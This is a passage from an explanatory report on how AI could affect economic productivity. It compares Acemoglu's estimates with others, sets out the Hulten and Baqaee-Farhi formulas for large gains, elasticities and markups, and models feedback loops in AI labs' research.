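| Acemoglu | None | 0.05–0.07 | TFP |
| Acemoglu | Includes extra capital | 0.09–0.16 | Labour productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | Broader exposure, cheaper AI | 0.68 | TFP |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Adoption forecasts by industry | Up to 0.9 | TFP |
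| Anthropic, first estimate | Savings from Claude's own ratings | 1.8 | Labour productivity |
| Anthropic, after counting failures | The same, for successful tasks | About 0.9 | Labour productivity |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | No profitability limit, larger gains | About 2 | TFP |

Comparisons between these estimates often mix the two measures. For example, a blog post in *AI Economics* (2026) reports a roughly 16-fold gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates, but it compares Acemoglu's figure for TFP with Anthropic's for labour productivity. Acemoglu's main estimate for labour productivity is 0.12 points, so Anthropic's first estimate is 15 times as high and its revised one about eight times as high.

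### Where faster research would enter the formula

The formula has no term for the speed of AI research. Research tasks inside the labs count like any other task, but they make up so little of GDP that speeding them up would have almost no direct effect.

Faster research could have a larger effect by changing the other inputs to the estimate. Better models could do more tasks, which would raise the exposed share. Cheaper models would be worth using for more of those tasks, and more capable models would save more labour on each one.

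Even a doubling of the labs' pace can add little to national productivity growth. In the computer vision study, AI becomes worthwhile for about half of exposed tasks after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and for about 80% if they fall by 50% a year. If the labs doubled their pace and fit two years of 22% falls into one, costs would fall by 39% a year, and the share of exposed tasks where AI is worthwhile would end up between 50% and 80%. With Acemoglu's other inputs, the TFP gain over the decade would rise from 1.4% to less than 2.3%, adding less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

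The effect is small because some tasks would have become profitable to automate later anyway, and the profitable share can't rise above 100%. The saving is also limited. If AI did every exposed task with no labour, the gain would be the labour cost of those tasks, which is 10.7% of GDP (the 20% exposed share × labour's 53.5% share of GDP). Faster model improvement can't raise the gain above that unless the exposed share rises.

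The earlier calculation, in which a decade of AI progress in one year added about 5 points to national growth, had no such limit because it held customers' spending shares constant. Acemoglu's formula includes only what AI saves on work people already do, so it would miss much of the benefit if customers used cheap AI for things no one does today.

### What Acemoglu leaves out

Acemoglu's estimate covers only automation and task complementarity. He discusses several other ways AI could affect productivity and explains why he leaves them out.

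He calls the first "deepening of automation", which means improving work that machines already do, such as IT security or automated quality control. He leaves it out because the tasks generative AI affects differ from those that robots and earlier software took over. As evidence, he notes that the jobs Eloundou and colleagues rated as most exposed to AI tended to be less exposed to robots.

He also leaves out useful new tasks and products, because they are hard to measure and he thinks the AI industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data. He says such tasks and products could raise productivity by more than savings on existing tasks do. For example, he would like to see a tool that gives electricians reliable information while they repair a fault. He thinks the best results may need new institutions and regulation.

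His reason for leaving out AI's effect on science is much shorter. He mentions Google DeepMind's work on protein structures and new crystals, but says that large-scale advances are unlikely within ten years. His model therefore holds constant the terms that would make the whole economy more productive. He does not completely rule out AI quickly transforming the whole economy, but says there is no evidence of it so far.

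Some of the omissions make the estimate too high. Small and medium-sized firms do many of the exposed tasks and may adopt AI slowly. Firms also have to reorganise to use a new technology, and Acemoglu cites research suggesting that the gains from digital technology could take 20 years to appear. He therefore regards 0.66% as an upper bound on the gains over the next decade.

New tasks can also raise GDP while making people worse off. To illustrate, Acemoglu added revenue from social media and online advertising to spending on cyberattacks and defence against them, which came to about 2% of GDP. He then applied a study of college students, who would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram but would also pay $19 a month for everyone they know to leave. On these figures, AI could raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He calls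 this very speculative and leaves it out of his main estimate.

### Criticism of the scope

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper sets aside the most important effects of AI and presents the rest as the total. Its strongest point is that Acemoglu says his numbers apply to all kinds of AI, but his reason for leaving out deepening, the improvement of work that machines already do, applies only to generative AI. The essay points out that companies use the same underlying technology to train robots, drive cars and detect credit card fraud, which are all examples of deepening. It also argues that much of the growth in the second industrial revolution came from electricity and better machine tools improving processes that were already mechanised.

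Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, give a theoretical reason why deepening matters. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves almost nothing. The main gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and AI becomes able to do it for $99. Switching saves the firm $1. If the cost of AI then halves, the firm saves another $49.50.

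Acemoglu's estimate has only part of this problem, because it uses savings from experiments in which AI's price was already well below the break-even point. But it holds those savings fixed for ten years, which is a serious omission because AI prices have been falling fast. The effect of this omission is limited, since once AI does the task for $1, further price falls can save at most another $1.

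The essay makes a similar objection to Acemoglu's inputs, which come from experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation models. It argues that few people in 2018 would have expected AI to affect graphic design or creative writing, and that today's exposure ratings are likely to miss future abilities in the same way. The newer experiments in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* support this objection, with larger gains than the 27% that Acemoglu used.

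The essay is less convincing on science. It is right that a single sentence is too little for what could be AI's largest effect, and it says that even moderate changes in how researchers work could double the rate of productivity growth. But it gives no estimate to support this, and faster research still has to lead to products before it can raise productivity. A commenter on the essay adds that Acemoglu's focus on automation is reasonable, but that he does not make clear how much he leaves out. That is somewhat unfair, since the introduction lists and explains the omissions. But the abstract does not, and people tend to quote the abstract's "no more than a 0.66% increase."

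Some economists infer AI's effect from corporate investment instead of the task formula. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold for the investment planned through 2027 to break even. In their most moderate scenario, this adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, several times what Acemoglu expects over a decade.

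This is evidence of what the companies expect, which may be wrong. The paper compares the spending with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. That boom ended in a wave of bankruptcies. But the scale of the spending weakens one of Acemoglu's assumptions. He expected AI to need little new investment beyond that of the companies that design and train the models, and their investment alone has been very large.

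### The case for the formula

Acemoglu defends the formula mainly as a constraint on forecasts for the next ten years or so. Anyone who predicts a large gain from AI doing existing work has to say which tasks AI will affect and how much it will save in each.

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years. If that means labour productivity, it implies a TFP gain of about 8.6% over the decade. At Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4%, firms would have to be using AI profitably in tasks worth 60% of GDP to produce that gain. A smaller share would be enough if the savings were larger, but a forecaster would need evidence that they are.

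The formula is much less useful as a limit on everything AI might do. It captures little of the effect of new products or scientific discoveries, and its result is only as reliable as its inputs. Acemoglu repeatedly warns that his numbers are only suggestive and that no one can estimate the inputs accurately.

Acemoglu thinks two developments would make a considerable difference to his conclusion, according to Walsh in *A new look at the economics of AI*, an article from MIT's business school that appeared after the Nobel prize. One is AI affecting a larger share of tasks within ten years. The other is AI models becoming better at making discoveries, such as new materials and drugs. Acemoglu's formula has an input for the first but not the second.

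## When a gain is too large for fixed shares

Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's formula both hold shares of GDP at their starting values, which hardly matters for a gain of a few percent. But many claims about AI involve tenfold or thousandfold gains, and people seldom keep spending the same fraction of their money on something that has become a thousand times cheaper.

### What happens when the share changes

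The theorem stays accurate over a large gain if the forecaster keeps updating the share. Suppose an industry becomes twice as productive while its share of GDP rises from 0.5% to 1%. The starting share gives a rise in output of 0.5% × ln(2), or 0.35%. The average share, 0.75%, gives 0.52%.

Baqaee and Farhi made this correction general in their 2019 paper. Their formula keeps the theorem as its first term and adds a second:

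growth in output ≈ weight × ln(gain) + ½ × (change in weight per unit of ln(gain)) × ln(gain)²

The second term adds half of the change in the weight. If the weight changes steadily, this is the same as using the average of the starting and final weights. The theorem is a first-order approximation because it uses only the first term.

The sign of the second term depends on the elasticity of substitution. If salt became ten times cheaper, its share of household spending would fall, because salt is a complement, with an elasticity below one. If flights became ten times cheaper, people would fly instead of taking long drives or train journeys, and might well spend more on flying. In that case flights are a substitute, with an elasticity above one. The theorem therefore overstates a large gain in a complement and understates a large gain in a substitute.

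For a small industry in an economy where workers can move freely, the second term is roughly ½ × (elasticity − 1) × ln(gain) times the first. At an elasticity of 2, that is 5% of the first term for a 10% gain, 35% for a doubling and 115% for a tenfold gain. When the gain is small, the answer is nearly the same at any ordinary elasticity, because the second term is proportional to the square of ln(gain), which is much smaller than ln(gain) itself.

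Baqaee and Farhi point out that the second term is close to zero for a very small industry. But the first term is just as small, so the second can't safely be ignored for AI labs.

### A tenfold and a thousandfold gain

The two-term formula is itself an approximation, and it fails for very large gains. For a thousandfold gain in a complement with an elasticity of 0.5 and a starting share of 0.5%, it predicts that national output will fall. Baqaee and Farhi also give an exact formula for a simple economy in which labour moves freely and every buyer has the same elasticity:

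Y = [(1 − s) + s × x^(σ − 1)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Y is output compared with its starting level, s is the industry's starting share, x is its gain and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula becomes x^s, which is the constant-share case. This table gives the rise in national output for an industry that starts at 0.5% of GDP, roughly the share of AI services in 2025:

| Gain in the industry | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
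|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 0.047% | 0.048% | 0.050% |
| 2-fold | 0.29% | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| 10-fold | 0.7% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 1,000-fold | 1.0% | 3.5% | Output is about six times as large |

At an elasticity of 2, the industry's share of spending rises from 0.5% to 4.8% after a tenfold gain and to 83% after a thousandfold gain. Most spending then goes to this industry, so each further gain raises output almost in proportion. At an elasticity of 0.5, the share falls to 0.16% and 0.016% after the same gains. Further gains add almost nothing, and even an infinite gain would raise output by only 1.0%.

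If workers can't change industries, the increase is smaller at either elasticity. A tenfold gain then adds 0.45% at an elasticity of 0.5, because the workers the industry no longer needs can't move to other industries. It adds 2.2% at an elasticity of 2, because the industry can't hire workers from elsewhere.

The elasticity therefore changes how large a gain at the labs would have to be to show. At a weight of 0.5%:

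| Elasticity | Gain for an extra 0.5 points | Gain for an extra 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.5-fold | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | More than 10,000-fold |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 2 | 2-fold | 3-fold |

With a weight of 0.1% and constant shares, a 148-fold gain is needed to raise output by half a percentage point. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, a sixfold gain is enough. If it is 0.5, no gain is enough, because output can rise by at most 0.2%.

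The result for a decade of AI progress in a single year depends even more on the elasticity of substitution. With constant shares, the extra growth was about 5 percentage points, which would be obvious. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is about 0.6 points, barely enough to stand out. If AI is a strong complement to everything else, an acceleration this large could therefore go unnoticed even if customers receive the improvement and statisticians measure it perfectly.

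METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace translated to about 0.23 points a year with constant shares. The same method gives 0.1 points at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.3 points at an elasticity of 2. A doubling could easily go undetected at 0.1 points but would be hard to miss at 1.3.

### Oil and the cost disease

Oil is the best-known example of a share that changed quickly. The exporters' cartel OPEC cut supply in the 1970s, and the price of crude rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $31 after a second round of cuts in 1979. Over those years, world spending on crude rose from 1.8% to 7.6% of world GDP. Buyers could not easily do without oil, so they paid far more for slightly less of it.

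Baqaee and Farhi estimated that oil production fell 13% below its trend between 1973 and 1980. With oil's 1972 share, the theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. With the average of the two shares, 4.7%, the loss is 0.61%, almost three times as much. They admit that the 13% is a rough estimate, but the ratio between the two losses doesn't depend on it. The ratio does depend on the assumption that the shortage caused the whole rise in spending on oil. The share's return to its old level by 1986, after prices collapsed, supports that assumption.

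A second calculation covers gains instead of losses and is more relevant to AI. The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending because their products become relatively expensive. Economists call this the cost disease. Televisions get cheaper every year, while a haircut takes about as long as it did in 1950, so haircuts take more of a household's budget than they would if both had improved equally.

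To measure the effect, Baqaee and Farhi calculated US TFP growth from 1948 to 2014 in two ways. TFP grew 68% when they updated each industry's weight every year and 87% when they kept the weights at their 1948 values, a gap of 19 percentage points that their abstract rounds to 20. A forecaster in 1948 who knew exactly how much every industry would improve but kept the weights fixed would have overestimated total growth by more than a quarter.

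Rising incomes may also explain part of the gap. As people get richer, they may spend more on services such as health care whatever happens to prices, and the calculation counts that shift too. The calculation is still good evidence that the shares of fast-improving industries have tended to fall over time, but it is weaker evidence about any single industry, since some, such as software, grew quickly for decades.

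When inputs are complements, a fall in productivity also lowers output by more than a proportional gain raises it. In the exact formula, with a share of 0.5% and an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold gain in productivity raises output by 0.7%, but a fall to a tenth of its starting level lowers output by 2.1%. If companies come to rely on AI as they rely on electricity, a long outage could show up in GDP more clearly than the improvements that made them rely on it.

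### Weak links

Some economists expect AI to follow the pattern of complements because most work consists of many tasks that all have to get done. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the scarcest task limits total output, which stays finite even with an infinite amount of the others.

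Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, and the customer needs all ten. If AI does one task instantly, the worker finishes the job in nine hours instead of ten and completes 11% more jobs. Output doubles if AI does five tasks, rises to five times its original level if AI does eight, and rises to ten times that level if AI does nine. Most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) draws the same conclusion for the whole economy, where growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

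Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, based on research into how easily companies replace labour with capital. That research mostly finds elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which they treat as an upper limit because the estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. At 0.3, an infinite gain in an industry that makes up 0.5% of GDP would raise output by only 0.7%.

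They also estimated that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. Making machines faster at a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping much, and growth continues because machines take over more tasks.

The 87% figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to work out which tasks machines took over in each period, a step they call "heroic". They also call the paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change. The general result is easier to believe than the exact figure because the ten-task example gives the same pattern without any data.

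In their forecast based on broad historical patterns, US growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. In another version, where the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive around 2060.

People who expect much faster change often object to the weak-link model. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows. Much of this is a disagreement about dates. In the ten-task example, two people can both accept the weak-link model, yet one will predict a doubling of output by 2040 because they expect AI to do five tasks by then,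 while the other will predict a tenfold increase because they expect it to do nine.

### Whether AI is a complement or a substitute

Computers give some idea of what to expect. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US private business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0%. Companies were buying far more computing power, but its price fell faster than their use of it grew.

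The weak-link model can explain both the rise and the fall. Within a single task, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes, so a company will use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements to each other. Spending on AI therefore rises when it takes over new tasks and falls when it gets cheaper at tasks it already does. Whether AI's share rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger at the time.

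New tasks seem to have the stronger effect at the moment. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold a year, while the amount of same-quality AI a dollar could buy grew about 16-fold a year. If the fall in price alone caused the extra spending, the elasticity would be about 1.3. With the slower price decline that Bontadini and colleagues measured, it would be about 2.7. Both figures are probably too high, because spending also grew as people were still finding out what AI could do and as newer models could do things that older ones couldn't at any price.

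Extrapolating from either figure quickly leads to absurd results. At an elasticity of 1.3, ten years of progress in one year would raise national output by about 50%, and no economy could move workers and equipment fast enough for that. Nakano and Nishimura found a more extreme case. In their example, two industries buy heavily from each other and the elasticity is 1.5. If each industry became about 1.7 times as productive, both products' prices would fall to zero. They trace this result to the assumption that buyers can substitute without limit, which is a good reason to distrust high elasticities when the gain is large.

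Bontadini and colleagues suggest watching how AI's share of income in different industries changes as its price falls. A rising share would point to AI substituting for labour, and a falling share to AI complementing it. They warn that the early response will understate the full one, because companies need time to reorganise, and that a rising national share could come mainly from the labs' own use of AI. Their own results look more like weak links than broad replacement of workers.

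The elasticity also depends on whether one lab improves or all of them do. Baqaee and Farhi note that products from different industries tend to be complements, while those from rival firms in the same industry tend to be substitutes. If Anthropic's models alone became ten times better, customers would switch from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's share would rise sharply. If all the labs improved together, customers would have no reason to switch, and the labs' combined share would depend on how much more AI their customers wanted.

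### When prices differ from costs

Even for a small gain, sales are the right weight only if prices equal costs. In the two-sector example, firm F bought $10 of materials from firm M, added $90 of labour and sold the result for $100. Suppose F has little competition and charges $125. GDP is now $125, and M's sales are 8% of it. But M's materials are still 10% of the cost of making the final product, so a 1% gain in M still frees enough labour to make about 0.1% more of everything, rather than the 0.08% implied by the 8% sales weight.

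Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, extend Hulten's theorem to cases like this. In an economy where labour is the only basic input, their formula is:

effect of a 1% gain = cost-based weight − percentage change in labour's share of income

The cost-based weight measures how much a producer contributes to its customers' costs, their customers' costs, and so on to the final buyer. It is 10% in the example. With several basic inputs, the last term becomes an average of the changes in their shares, weighted by how much each contributes to costs.

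That last term measures the effect of workers moving between firms. Suppose one firm charges $40 for something that takes one $20 hour of labour to make, while everyone else sells at cost. An hour of labour produces goods worth $40 to buyers at that firm and $20 elsewhere, so moving an hour there adds $20 to output. Only that firm makes a profit, so the move also lowers labour's share of income, and that fall enters the formula as an extra gain. In an efficient economy the term is zero.

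For firms that sell directly to households, the formula reduces to the sales weight multiplied by a correction:

correction = 1 + (σ − 1) × (1 − average markup ÷ the firm's markup)

A markup is the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. The table gives the correction when the average firm sells at cost:

| The lab's price | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of cost | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
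| Equal to cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the cost | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Seven times the cost | 0.57 | 1 | 1.86 |

A zero in the first row means a gain in efficiency adds nothing to GDP. Customers pay only half of what the lab's service costs, so the service already uses too many resources. A gain makes it cheaper, which draws in still more workers and chips, and the added waste cancels out the gain. If customers paid less than half of the cost, a gain would lower GDP.

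The cost that matters here is the cost of serving one more customer. Most of a lab's spending goes on research instead, so its large losses don't show that it belongs in that row. Judging by its third-quarter revenue and growth rates, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Tom's Hardware estimated it spent on computing for paying customers. The true markup is lower, because Anthropic also pays sales partners and support staff, but its paid services probably still belong in the lower half of the table.

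At an elasticity of 2, a high markup can nearly double the effect of a gain but no more, because the correction never exceeds the elasticity. The markup is a smaller source of error than the choice of weight for the labs.

The correction assumes that the lab passes its savings on to customers, but a lab could keep its price unchanged and take the savings as profit. Suppose it sells $100 of services that cost $14 to provide, and it halves that cost. Customers pay and use as much as before, and the economy gains the $7 of computing that the lab no longer needs. Hulten's theorem would apply the doubling of productivity to all $100 of sales and predict a gain of about $69. A lab with high margins can therefore become much more efficient with very little effect on GDP until it lowers its price, by choice or because of competition.

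Free services have the opposite problem, because the theorem gives no gain for a service without sales. But if a lab spends $1 billion a year on computing for free users and then needs only half as much to answer the same questions, the country can use $500 million of computing for something else.

New suppliers are another case in which starting shares mislead, because a product that isn't yet on sale has a share of zero. Baqaee and colleagues studied manufacturers in Belgium and found that a manufacturer's unit costs fall by about 0.3% when its number of suppliers rises by 1%. Under perfect competition, costs wouldn't fall, because the price would leave buyers with no extra benefit from a new supplier. They attribute about half of Belgium's productivity growth from 2002 to 2018 to companies gaining more suppliers than they lost. A company that buys AI for the first time also gains a supplier,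 but nobody has measured whether its costs fall by a similar amount.

Markups can also raise measured productivity when no firm has discovered anything. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2014 came from workers and capital moving to firms with high markups, which had been smaller than was best for society. They urge caution about the number because they had to fill many gaps in the data and observed markups only for firms in one financial database. If the labs have high markups, national TFP would rise as customers shifted their spending to AI, even if the models stopped improving.

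## Why research output does not behave like ordinary output

Shares and markups affect how much a productivity gain adds to GDP, but those calculations took the gain as given. Hulten's theorem is static, so it gives the effect of a gain in one industry at one moment and doesn't explain where the gain came from or whether it will lead to more. This hardly matters for most industries. If a baker becomes 10% more productive, people get more bread, but the extra bread doesn't make anyone a better baker. But a discovery can raise productivity in other industries for years, and it can change how fast later discoveries come.

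### What a discovery is worth

Suppose households spend $100 a day on bread, and bakers pay a firm that designs ovens $1 a day. The design firm's Domar weight is 0.01. If its engineers become twice as productive, then under the theorem GDP rises by 0.01 × ln(2), or 0.7%, which is the country's gain from cheaper design work.

Now suppose the engineers use their new speed to design a better oven, and every baker can make 5% more bread from the same inputs. GDP rises by 5%, about seven times as much. The theorem counts this gain, but as an improvement in baking, with the bakers' weight of 1. A forecaster who knew only that design work had sped up, and multiplied the speedup by the design firm's weight, would miss most of the effect.

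The firm's sales would reflect the oven's full value if it could charge bakers for all of it. Usually it can't, because ideas differ from loaves. Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that doubling the inputs to ordinary production at least doubles output, since people can do the same thing twice. A second copy of the same blueprint adds no value, but one blueprint can serve every baker at once, and rival designers can learn from it without paying. Economists call these unpaid benefits spillovers, and Hulten's theorem assumes there are none.

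Research spending measures the cost of looking for ideas, which can be far less than the value other people eventually get from them. The Domar weight already includes the later benefits of extra capital, but it leaves out spillovers from research, because the firms that benefit never paid for them.

### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the pace of discovery to research effort and to how far technology has already advanced. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a version that Charles Jones published in 1995:

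growth rate of technology = constant × effort^λ ÷ technology^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder discoveries become as technology advances. If effort grows steadily, technology settles at the growth rate where the two forces cancel out:

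technology growth = (λ ÷ β) × growth in effort

The ratio λ ÷ β is the return to research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at about one third for the whole US economy, so research effort has to grow about 3% a year to produce 1% annual growth in technology. In semiconductors, the number of researchers grew a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips, which implies a return of about 5. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek cite estimates somewhat above 1.

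A one-off doubling of research effort speeds up progress at first. As the remaining ideas get harder to find, growth falls back to its old rate, but technology stays permanently ahead of where it would have been. It ends up 26% ahead at a return of one third, and 32 times as advanced at a return of 5. The estimate for chips is probably too high, because it assumes that chip makers learned nothing from other industries.

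The outcome changes if technology supplies the research effort. Better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If the return to research is above 1, each round produces more than enough extra effort to offset the growing difficulty, and progress keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

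Trammell and Korinek conclude that, at the economy-wide return of one third, automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth with a constant population, though they still expect a temporary surge. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Acemoglu's forecast leaves out this effect on science.

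Adding researchers may not help as much as the formula implies. Trammell argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them in sequence. He calls the tools that let people or AI agents divide up such work "parallelization technology". If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly, the acceleration is slower, and below a certain rate there is no lasting acceleration. We can't tell from past data which case applies, because human research teams rarely grew fast enough to reach the limit.

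Researchers also differ in ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes simple models in which enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. Its own model separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently AI does them.

### The feedback loop inside a lab

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by two METR researchers and seven other economists, applies this reasoning to "self-sustaining acceleration" in AI labs. The paper starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a lab can train an equally capable model with less computing. By one measure, algorithmic efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Higher efficiency gives a lab more capable models, which help its researchers find further improvements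 in efficiency.

Efficiency also affects later discoveries directly. Earlier advances may make new ones easier, or they may use up the easy ideas. The total feedback is the sum of the two effects:

total feedback = direct effect of efficiency on discovery + (effect of efficiency on capabilities × effect of capabilities on discovery)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself when their total is above one.

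Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and the two effects in the brackets are 0.5 and 1, for a total of 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. When efficiency rises by 10%, the lab makes about 8% more progress each month in absolute terms. But its efficiency is 10% higher, so its percentage growth rate falls. If the total were 1.2, monthly progress would rise by about 12% and the growth rate would go up, even with no more staff or chips.

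The strength of the feedback can change over time. If AI can help with only some parts of research, or the lab runs short of data or of chips for experiments, it weakens and an acceleration could fade out.

### What the numbers suggest

To test the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both tripled every year. Labs therefore needed three times the effort each year to keep progress at the same pace.

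The acceleration can sustain itself only if better models supply that tripling of effort. In past data, the index rose about 7 points with each tripling of algorithmic efficiency. If each point raised research productivity by 15%, 7 points would raise it about 2.7-fold, close to the necessary tripling. The paper's threshold of 15% per point comes from this calculation.

The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, although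 it appears to be getting stronger.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. At 9% a point, AI supplies a little over half of the growth in effort that steady progress requires, and outside inputs have to supply only the rest. If the loop stayed at that strength and outside inputs kept growing as before, algorithmic progress would eventually run about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace is therefore compatible with a loop that is well short of self-sustaining. The match may be a coincidence, since both figures are uncertain.

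The fourfold gain is the engineers' estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. But these are averages, and the last few points may have been worth more than 9% each, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

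The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper uses a tripling each year but also lists other estimates. The table shows the threshold that each would imply if research effort still tripled every year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis of the estimate | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Early-stage training, small models | 42% |
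| 2.5-fold | Early-stage training, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | The paper's assumption | 15% |
| 10-fold | The whole process of building a model | 7% |

With the last estimate, the 9% figure would be above the threshold and the conclusion would reverse. But that combination may set the threshold too low, because research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort means each unit of effort achieved less, which raises the threshold again.

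Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to measure the link from better models to research, based on what labs spend. If a lab spends its money sensibly, the share of its research budget that goes on running AI researchers shows roughly how much its research depends on them. The paper combines this share with estimates of how far a better model can replace more computing. On those estimates, which are several years old, a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. No one outside the labs knows the actual share. At OpenAI it must have been tiny until recently, since a share can grow 100-fold only if it starts at 1% or less.

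Other evidence also suggests that the loop is strengthening. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In their note on the paper, the two METR researchers describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part.

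A lab's rate of progress does not by itself show which side of the threshold it is on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a separate model with a similar threshold of one. In that model, a lab with many chips and researchers can progress quickly even if its self-improvement loop is weak. Another lab can cross the threshold and still look ordinary for a while, because each gain takes time to feed back through the next AI model.

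Burtsev also found that labs can cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose two labs each get back 0.6 of any gain through their own loops and another 0.5 through learning from each other, for a total of 1.1. An estimate for Anthropic alone could therefore understate the feedback across the industry.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a strong loop might not affect the economy much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help a lab improve its algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in other work. The loop requires only narrow capabilities. A model could become excellent at speeding up training code without becoming better at managing a warehouse or advising a patient.

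The difference depends partly on how easy it is to check the work. A researcher can measure within hours whether a change to an algorithm saves computing power. Mathematics and much programming are also easy to check, so Cunningham and colleagues expect fast progress there first. A company may need months to find out whether a marketing plan worked.

In their model, broad capabilities accelerate only if total feedback stays above one after adjusting for how well algorithmic progress carries over to broad work. Suppose total feedback is 1.2, but the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities weakens by 0.3% with every 1% gain in efficiency. The adjusted total is then 0.9. Research inside the lab keeps accelerating, but models improve more and more slowly at everything else.

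The weak-link problem can also arise within research itself. Suppose training a model involves two steps that need equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only the second. A tenfold improvement in that step makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement in that step alone can more than double the efficiency of the whole. Labs could have a "growth spurt", as the paper calls it, that ends when the second step needs so little computing that improving it further barely helps.

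Current evidence fits the narrow pattern. Models outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, respondents expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey can't show whether models lack broad skills or firms have been slow to use them, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

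Progress on a narrow goal may lead to broader gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve test scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with all kinds of work.

### Links between research sectors

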